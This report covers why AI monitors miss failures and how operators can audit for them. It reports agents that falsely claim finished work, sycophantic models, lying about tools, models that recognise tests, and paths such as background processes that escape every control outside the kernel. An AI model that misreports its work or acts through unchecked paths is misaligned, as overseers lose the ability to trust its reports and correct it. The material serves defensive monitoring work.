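A legal duty to report would not settle where to set the threshold for reporting. If the law punished companies for missed threats but not for needless reports, their safest policy would be to report almost everyone, and the police would have to find the few urgent cases among thousands. The Canadian banking system suggests a better arrangement, in which banks report to a financial intelligence agency that analyses the reports and passes only some of them on to the police.

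Something similar may be possible for conversations. Giansante reports that talks between Canada's AI minister and OpenAI's chief executive centred on having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police. The company would then no longer make that decision itself, and the police would not have to handle every flag. But this would add a stage of review, and the experts would have to work fast enough that urgent cases did not wait behind the others.

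## Why some failures raise no alarm

A silent failure raises no alarm when it happens, so the system keeps running as if nothing were wrong until a user complains or somebody checks the result. Even a badly timed flag is more useful, because it gives an operator something to investigate. Silent failures have five main causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

- The failure is outside what the monitor looks for. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs that play video games, along with checks on those programs. In a submarine game, one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the divers on board. When a change to the game made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one. The check therefore never gave a verdict, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.
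- The monitor looks for the failure but scores it below the threshold. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested a detector for agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims and missed the other 28%.
- Each case looks normal, and only the population has changed. If a chatbot starts agreeing with its users a little more often, no single answer proves that anything is wrong, because the old version sometimes agreed with them too.
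- No monitor checks the action or the traffic. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers could not flag anything on the contractor channel where they were off, however accurate they were elsewhere.
- The evidence appears later and somewhere else. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that reported fixing a database. The same errors came back when the user restarted the server.

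### What no threshold can fix

Lowering the threshold helps when failed cases tend to score higher than sound ones. Advani's detector caught 89% of the false claims when it flagged 20% of runs, though the share of flags that were correct fell from 50% to 31%. But if failed and sound cases leave the same records, neither a different threshold nor a more capable monitor can separate them.

A record is everything the monitor reads about a case, such as a prompt and its answer. The total variation distance measures how much the records of failed cases differ from those of sound ones. For any yes-or-no question about a record, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, the share of yes answers may differ between failed and sound cases. The distance is the largest difference that any such question can produce. It is 0 if both kinds of case produce the same records equally often, and 1 if one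 can always tell from the record whether the case failed.

A monitor is itself a yes-or-no question, because it either flags a record or does not. The two shares to compare are then its recall and its false-positive rate, so

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves an equivalent limit. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves it for any check that reads only a transcript, including one that decides partly at random. Unlike the earlier proof about fast filters, this one holds however much computing power the monitor has.

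Suppose the distance is 0.1 and the operator can accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Recall is then at most 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101, or 10.1%, so at least 89.9% of failures raise no alarm.

Recall can be far lower than 10.1%. A monitor can get close to that figure only if about a tenth of the failures leave a trace that sound cases almost never leave. Suppose instead that the only difference is a phrase that appears in 60% of failed records and 50% of sound ones. The distance is still 0.1, but a monitor that flags every record with the phrase would wrongly flag half of all sound cases. To reduce that false-alarm rate to 0.1%, it could flag only one in 500 of the records with the phrase, and its recall would be 0.12%.

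The solution is to change what the monitor reads. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise medicine leaflets for patients, and one summary omits the warning against taking the drug with blood thinners. A monitor that receives only the summary cannot detect the omission, because the same text could accurately summarise the leaflet for a drug with no such warning. Lowering the threshold would flag the good summary along with the bad one. If the monitor also receives the leaflet, the records for the two cases differ, because only one leaflet contains a warning that the summary lacks. Extra information can never reduce the distance between the two cases, and here it could raise that distance close to 1.

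Even with the necessary information, a monitor has to use it correctly, and the earlier tests of session monitors showed that more context can make a monitor worse. Xu tested this with chats in which an assistant states a customer's personal detail and the monitor has to judge whether it belongs to somebody else. When the correct and incorrect values were equally plausible, language models did no better than chance, as the limit requires. Giving them the correct value from the database raised accuracy only to 68.2%. Giving them a comparison rule and asking them to imagine a second run of the same request left accuracy at 50.4%. All six models tested scored 100% when they had both the correct value and an explicit rule for comparing it with the answer.

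Comparing one value with another is much easier than comparing a leaflet with a summary, so the hospital should not expect 100%. But the result suggests giving the monitor the leaflet and telling it to check the summary for each of the leaflet's warnings.

Monitors also fail to use evidence they already have. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while nine language models averaged about 60%. Telling the models what to check raised the average to 83.8%. Some silent failures are therefore easy to fix once somebody has thought of them.

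The programs that Cao and colleagues studied had the same weakness. The agents' own checks missed between 52% and 89% of failures in four of five settings, and changing the alarm threshold did not make the checks usable. In the submarine game, adding 32 randomly chosen measurements from the game's records cut the misses from 52% to 4%. OpenAI's Codex also wrote much better checks for new programs after the researchers explained that only a failed check would bring it back for repairs, and its misses in the submarine game fell from 69% to 6%.

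When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number without explaining the purpose, the resulting monitors missed nothing but raised an alarm in 99.8% of games where nothing had changed.

### Slightly worse answers from Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in its servers that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

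| Fault | What users could notice | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Poorer answers | 5 August | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting disrupted the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Poorer answers, but not consistently | 25 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

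Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups of users. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but at first the company could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The first fault ran for 30 days before a fix went out.

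Tests of answer quality struggle to detect such a fault when it affects few requests. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose that 90% of normal answers pass a quality test, compared with 70% of misrouted ones. The overall pass rate then falls from 90% to 89.84%, and Anthropic would have to test about 140,000 answers before the drop was twice the typical chance variation. On 31 August, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour. At that level the pass rate would fall to 86.8%, and about 350 answers would be enough.

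The average also did not show how unevenly the fault affected users. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The misrouted answers resembled ordinary weak answers. A log of input lengths and server types would presumably have shown each mismatch directly, and might have exposed the fault much sooner. It would not have helped with the compiler bug, which came and went with unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

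About six months after Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its live systems, users again noticed a decline before the company's tests did, this time in Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic had reduced the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. It reversed the change on 7 April. A caching bug and an instruction to write more briefly added to the decline. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each change affected different traffic at different times.

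According to InfoQ (2026), the internal checks failed because staff were using different versions of the software from customers, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. One outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but her method suits this kind of failure because it compares many sessions over time instead of judging each one separately.

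### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before release, the model generally did well on prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

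User approval was a poor test for sycophancy because people often enjoy agreement. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. If a company both trains and tests a model partly on user approval, the test is likely to reward the same mistakes as the training.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days. Anthropic's faults took weeks to identify. Scale probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI changed the model's behaviour for its users generally, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI's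 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), while Anthropic's first fault initially affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

Ordinary moderation classifiers would not raise an alarm over flattery, because it is not one of the harms they score. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for flattery and related behaviour, such as claiming to have a body or failing to correct a user who treats the chatbot as a person. It contains 969 opening messages, about a third of them written by real users and the rest adapted from real conversations. The researchers checked the replies of 26 models against nine rules.

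Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. The average rate across all models was 54% for flattery and 63% for failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. Huang and colleagues chose messages that had drawn violations from older models, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience. The results still show that a model can do well on general benchmarks and break these rules often.

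The benchmark also tests longer chats, using 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. Grok-4.7's violation rate rose to 20.1% and GPT-6 Astra's to 24.0%. However, a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule, so a longer chat gives it more chances to fail. If each reply had a 13.8% chance of breaking a rule and the replies were independent, two replies would produce a rate of about 26%. The higher rates therefore don't show that models behave worse as a chat goes on.

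The rankings are better evidence that testing only first replies can miss problems. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place on opening messages to 14th in the longer chats, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in those chats.

### Agents that report success

An agent can hide a failure by describing its work incorrectly, with or without anything like an intent to deceive. Several groups have measured this in different ways. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and checked which files the models had opened. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace. Yang and colleagues examined reports from real programming sessions, and Advani used simulated customer service and AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps.

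| Source | Cases counted | Share with a false or misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs in which the agent reported a result | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left at least one file unopened | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports on real programming work | 37.2% |
| *AutoBuddy* | All tasks the agents carried out | 5.3% |

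The figures differ mostly because they have different denominators. The lowest is a share of all tasks, including those that went well, and includes only cases where the agent claimed to have finished but had changed nothing that the test could grade. The highest is a share of incomplete reviews, and includes both reports that claimed full coverage and reports that didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues also made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 37.2% figure is the most relevant to everyday programming, though it includes any report with at least one unsupported claim.

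False claims of a complete review can hide serious mistakes. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew the review was unfinished.

Having a second model read the run and decide whether the agent succeeded worked poorly in Advani's tests on the customer-service runs. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions, and the best AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier based on word statistics reached about 0.83. The judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success, but false reports contain such messages too. An operator who could review 10% of runs would find 13% of the false claims using the best judge and 72%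 using the classifier. However, the classifier depends on the vocabulary of its field, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Checking each claim against what the agent did is more promising. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the agent's earlier actions, guided by a list of common types of false claims. Its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93.06%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when prompted with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

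Even this comparison can fail if the record does not contain the result. In the database case, the agent did change the code, but its new routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment. A careful reader of the code might have noticed, but the fault became obvious only when the user restarted the server. Errors can also go unnoticed in work that nobody opens for weeks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases a user who later discovered that one of 15 files had never been updated, although the agent had reported that it was.

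False claims may be less common when the user can check the result independently. In the telecoms part of Advani's customer-service test, the simulated customer could check the state of the system, and false claims made up 3% of failures. In the airline and retail parts, where only the agent had access, they made up 45% and 47%. The telecoms result comes from one field with 15 false claims, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

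### Actions that no control checks

An agent can act in ways that never pass through a monitor. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to online tools, commands on its own computer and jobs it leaves with a scheduler. It also identifies which paths a control can check from each of the usual positions. The counts below leave out paths where whether a control can check them depends on the installation.

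| Position of the control | Paths it can check, of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of online tools | 1 | The content of each tool request |
| Gateway that also handles tools on the same computer | 3 | The content of each tool request |
| Permission checks in the agent's own software | 5 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | Low-level events, such as opening a file |

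Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends several layers of controls because no single one can catch every issue. The guardscope analysis adds that the layers have to be in different places, because five paths escape every control outside the kernel, however many an operator combines. One is a background process that outlives the tool call that started it. Another is a file that the agent's software writes directly, without a tool call to inspect. Adding a gateway to the software's own permission checks provides more detail about some actions but covers none of the five paths.

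A control in the kernel covers far more, but it cannot identify the tool or session behind an event. It might record that a program opened a customer file, but not whether the user asked it to.

Toyoda and colleagues also ran real products on 15 fixed actions and compared each product's log with the record of a separate sensor in the kernel. A gateway and permission checks together examined all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included direct network connections, file writes and access to credentials, took effect without any check. ActPlane, the kernel product they tested, also examined seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it monitors only certain kinds of kernel event.

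The test used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis of the designs. It also measured whether a control examined an action, not whether it made the right decision. Still, an operator who relied on either product's log would have had no record of eight of the agent's 15 actions, and would have received no alarm if one of those eight had done damage.

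## Finding failures that the monitors miss

A company can look for silent failures without waiting for an alarm. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Method | Silent failures it can find | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of unflagged traffic | Common failures of any kind, including ones nobody expected | At the next audit | Rare failures, and failures that leave no trace in the record |
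| Test questions with known answers | Server faults, falling quality, monitors that are switched off | Hours for a large fault, days or weeks for a slight one | Subjects outside the questions, and faults that affect only some users |
| Comparison with an earlier model | Changes too small to notice in one answer | Often before release | Faults that both versions share, or that arise only in live use |
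| Check of the real result | False claims of finished work | Seconds after the run, if the result exists by then | Correct results reached in a forbidden way |
| User complaints | Failures that appear after the conversation | Hours to weeks | Failures that users enjoy or do not notice |

### How many cases to audit

In an audit, people or a model judge a random sample of the traffic that no monitor flagged. Nobody has to guess in advance what a failure looks like, but the sample has to be large enough to contain one. If a share p of cases have failed, the chance that n random cases include at least one failure is

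1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure affects 1% of cases, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one instance. An auditor who finds nothing in 299 samples can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For rare failures, the required sample size is about 3 divided by the failure rate. The last column assumes five minutes of review per case.

| Failure rate | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Reviewing time |
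|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

Reviewing the three million cases in the bottom row would take about 125 people a year. A model could read them instead, but if it wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with no failure, people would have to check about 90,000 flagged cases to find roughly three real failures.

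This is also why recall is hard to measure for rare harms. The hypothetical monitor at the beginning of the report missed ten harmful conversations among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, or about one in a million. A company would need to audit about three million conversations to have a good chance of finding at least one of the ten.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI audit that searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The researchers assumed that the automated audit would recognise a new kind once it had appeared ten times. For ten appearances to be almost certain, the expected number has to be about 20, which is 0.00286% of the samples, or one in 35,000. The audit is therefore only weak evidence against kinds of misbehaviour rarer than that.

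An auditor can find somewhat rarer failures by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. For example, a company might review one in ten of the cases that scored just below the monitor's threshold and one in 10,000 of the others. To estimate the total, it would count each failure in the first group as ten and each failure in the second as 10,000. This works well for failures that scored just below the threshold, but the audit will probably miss those that scored very low, and finding even one of them would add 10,000 to the estimate.

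### Test questions on the live service

A company can test its live service by sending questions as a customer would and comparing the answers with the correct ones. It can test monitors the same way. On the contractor channel where Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off, a daily test prompt that the classifiers were supposed to block would probably have exposed the gap within a day. One prompt is enough to detect a control that has failed completely, provided the test includes the affected channel.

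Small drops in quality require far more questions. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% correct takes about 8,150 answers from before the change and 8,150 from after it. Detecting a fall to 90% takes about 430 from each period. At 1,000 questions a day, with the earlier answers already on file, the company would need about eight days to detect the smaller fall and less than half a day to detect the larger one.

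Using the same questions both times reduces the number needed. If 2% of questions go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, about 2,350 questions are enough to detect the resulting one-point fall in accuracy.

Customers can run such tests too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a version that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigned to the possible choices. A shift in these probabilities suggests that the provider has changed something. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details. The method detected changes at least as well as a quiz-style test, and tracking one service costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the quiz-style test.

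A shift in probabilities does not show whether the answers have become worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which covers services that return only text, lists fine-tuning, compression and new system instructions among the possible changes. Some of these may be improvements. Operators could sensibly run the cheap test constantly and the expensive quiz only after the test detects a change.

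Test questions can miss a fault that affects only some users. Anthropic's misrouting fault tended to affect the same users repeatedly, so questions sent from a few test accounts might have missed it. Models can also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This matters if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but not for faults such as compiler bugs.

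### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI avoids most of this problem by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing the last answer and having the new model write another. Models acting as graders then count various kinds of misbehaviour in the answers. Because both models receive the same conversations, the comparison can reveal a slight change in behaviour that no single answer would show. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these replays as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

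The method forecasts some behaviours much better than others. These are four of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, measured in cases per 100,000 answers. The team finalised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the live results.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
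| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. But it forecast a large fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. The live rate of calculator hacking tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they expect they can reduce.

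Across all 20 categories, the replay's forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. They were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay is therefore a good way to look for large changes before release, but a forecast of improvement is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Live comparisons are still necessary, because a replay generates only one new answer and old conversations don't include uses that a new feature makes possible. But live comparisons are hard to interpret, because users change as well as models. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more while a single model was in service than it did between one model and the next.

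### Checking the result and listening to users

An operator can detect an agent's false claim by looking up the result. If the agent reports a refund, for example, a program can check whether the payment system contains one. Advani used such checks to identify the false claims described earlier. The checks work within seconds if the operator can read the relevant system and knows what the correct result should be. But many tasks, such as writing a research summary, have no result to look up.

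A correct result can also hide a violation. Advani cites research on "corrupt success", which found that 27% to 78% of the successes recorded by a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure. An agent that refunds the right amount without checking the customer's eligibility makes the same payment as one that followed the rules, so someone has to check the steps to detect the difference.

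Users sometimes supply evidence that the company does not have. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained.

In addition to using formal complaints, OpenAI has its models search past conversations for users who become more frustrated or upset. Sheahan reports that such conversations are about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. That makes them a good place to look, but most violations may still be in other conversations. For example, if users become more upset in 10% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation compared with 2% of the rest, that 10% contains only 18% of all violations. The search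 is also poorly suited to finding flattery.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Large audits usually depend on a model as the grader, and its mistakes distort the result. Suppose a grader flags 5% of the answers in an audit, and earlier tests have shown that it has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The flagged share combines correct and false flags:

flagged share = recall × failure rate + false-positive rate × (1 − failure rate)

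Solving for the failure rate gives the correction:

failure rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

= (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 2.6%

In a sample of 10,000 answers, about 260 would be failures. The grader would flag 208 of them, along with 292 sound answers, for a total of 500. The uncorrected failure rate is therefore nearly twice the true rate, even though the grader misses a fifth of the failures.

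This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent formula for the share of correct answers. The estimator assumes that the grader's recall is higher than its false-positive rate and that the human labels are correct. Both rates must also be the same in the audited traffic as in the calibration set, the sample of human-labelled answers that the company uses to measure them.

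A small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose the 3% came from 15 mistakes on 500 sound answers. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 4.9%, which would put the failure rate anywhere from 4.1% down to 0.1%. The company should therefore spend most of its labelling budget on sound answers. In this example, the error formula that Lee and colleagues use implies labelling about 16 sound answers for each failed one.

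*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly judged three of the 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate of roughly 1% to 9%, so the correction could be quite uncertain if similar pairs were rare. The researchers included this uncertainty in their margins of error, but they had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same across all the pairs.

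That assumption is especially doubtful for unflagged traffic. If the monitor and the grader are similar models, the grader may tend to miss the same failures the monitor missed. Its recall in the audit would then be below 80%, and the true failure rate above 2.6%. Differences in grader error can also distort comparisons between model versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models requires the grader to make mistakes at the same rate on each of them. That rate could change if a new model's outputs are more persuasive and mislead the grader more often.

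### How reliable the graders are

In recent tests, how well model graders agree with people varies widely by task. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a university's policy assistant. The model's agreement with human raters, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.400 on whether answers were grounded in the source documents but only 0.144 on whether they were correct. It also gave higher correctness scores, averaging 1.442 points out of 2 compared with the human raters' 1.240.

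Newer models may do better. *InsightPro* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated at 0.59 with experts' scores, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. However, the experts agreed only modestly, so matching them is not a demanding test, and the result may not apply to customer conversations. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also warns that combining the labels of people who disagree can make a grader look as good as a human when it is not.

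Agent runs are harder to grade because the evidence may be spread over a long log. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), graders agreed well with people on narrow questions about programming agents, such as whether an agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and a simple method using 48 screenshots from each run did as well as more elaborate ones. Of the two grading models it examined closely, one tended to reject successful runs and the other to accept failed ones. Replacing the grader halfway through a series of audits could therefore make it look as if the agent had changed.

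High recall can be meaningless if nobody checks how often the grader flags correct runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs by a simulated customer-service agent and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a skipped eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter grader that read only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the original correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

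When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs, but it mostly missed false promises added to the reply. The 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of its flags would be correct. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run.

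Operators should therefore test a grader on their own traffic before they trust it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives an example of a minimum standard. Each grader had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, with no more than 15% of its accusations of lying being wrong, on both the examples used to develop the instructions and a set of new ones. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met this standard. Each set had just 30 examples, which is enough to reject a bad grader but too few to measure a good one precisely.

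### Matching detection to the agent

No operator can check everything this thoroughly, so it has to decide which agents need the most attention. In September 2025, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil-society groups, proposed criteria for which agents most need real-time detection, meaning automated monitoring that can stop an agent or alert a person while the agent is still working. It said the need is greater when an agent's actions have high stakes, when they are hard to reverse, and when the agent has broad "affordances", meaning that its design lets it do a lot.

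| Factor | More need for detection | Less need |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; tasks that affect health or safety | Scheduling; summarising content |
| Reversibility | Moving money; deleting data; sending messages | Working in a test environment |
| Affordances | Choosing and combining tools freely; memory that lasts across sessions | Fixed tools and workflows |

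These examples from Partnership on AI are a useful starting point, but the type of task can be a misleading guide to the stakes. Summarising content is on the low-stakes list, yet the hospital's summaries of medicine leaflets would also count as a task that affects health. The operator should judge the stakes by the worst plausible consequence. Whether a later audit is good enough also depends partly on whether the action can be reversed, since an operator can correct a wrong calendar entry after a weekly audit but can't recall a confidential email.

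Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, complain that companies currently choose what to monitor according to engineering budgets rather than risks. (Srikumar also worked on the Partnership on AI report.) The two recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and point to network engineers, who may log only one in 1,000 data packets. Sampling that thinly makes sense for an agent that summarises meeting notes. But if a serious failure happened ten times, a one-in-1,000 sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any instance of it.

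### Preventing harm without detecting it

Some controls reduce harm even if nobody ever notices the failure. Suppose an agent can issue no more than $2,000 in refunds a day. Then

maximum loss = $2,000 × days until someone notices

The agent's daily limit caps the company's losses, however badly its monitors perform. If the company takes 30 days to discover that the agent is paying the wrong people, it loses at most $60,000. If a weekly audit finds the problem, it loses at most $14,000. However, honest customers have to wait for an employee once the agent reaches its daily limit.

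Making actions reversible gives people more time to catch mistakes. An email system can hold messages for ten minutes, and a database can keep deleted records for 30 days. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen argues that such measures complement detection because a bad action need not matter until someone has reviewed it. But someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that this can take hours or days, so a ten-minute delay will often be too short. Longer delays make the agent less useful, and no delay helps once private data has reached a stranger.

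Required confirmation stops an action until a person approves it. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each confirmation takes ten seconds, approving them takes about 33 minutes. Someone who has approved 199 harmless actions may also pay little attention to the next one. Confirmation works better when the agent asks only about actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and when the request includes the relevant evidence. An employee who sees only the correct refund amount can't tell that the agent skipped the eligibility check.

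For harms that are easy to name and hard to undo, it makes sense to restrict the agent first and use detection for what remains. An operator can limit how much money an agent can send without predicting why it might send money to the wrong person. Srikumar and Nguyen object to relying on prevention alone because "constraints alone assume you can predict failures". They have a point, since a spending limit doesn't stop an agent from giving bad medical advice.

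Preventive controls can fail silently too. If an engineer accidentally gives an agent permission to delete customer records, nothing happens until the agent uses it. A test agent that regularly attempts the forbidden action on dummy records would reveal the mistake first.
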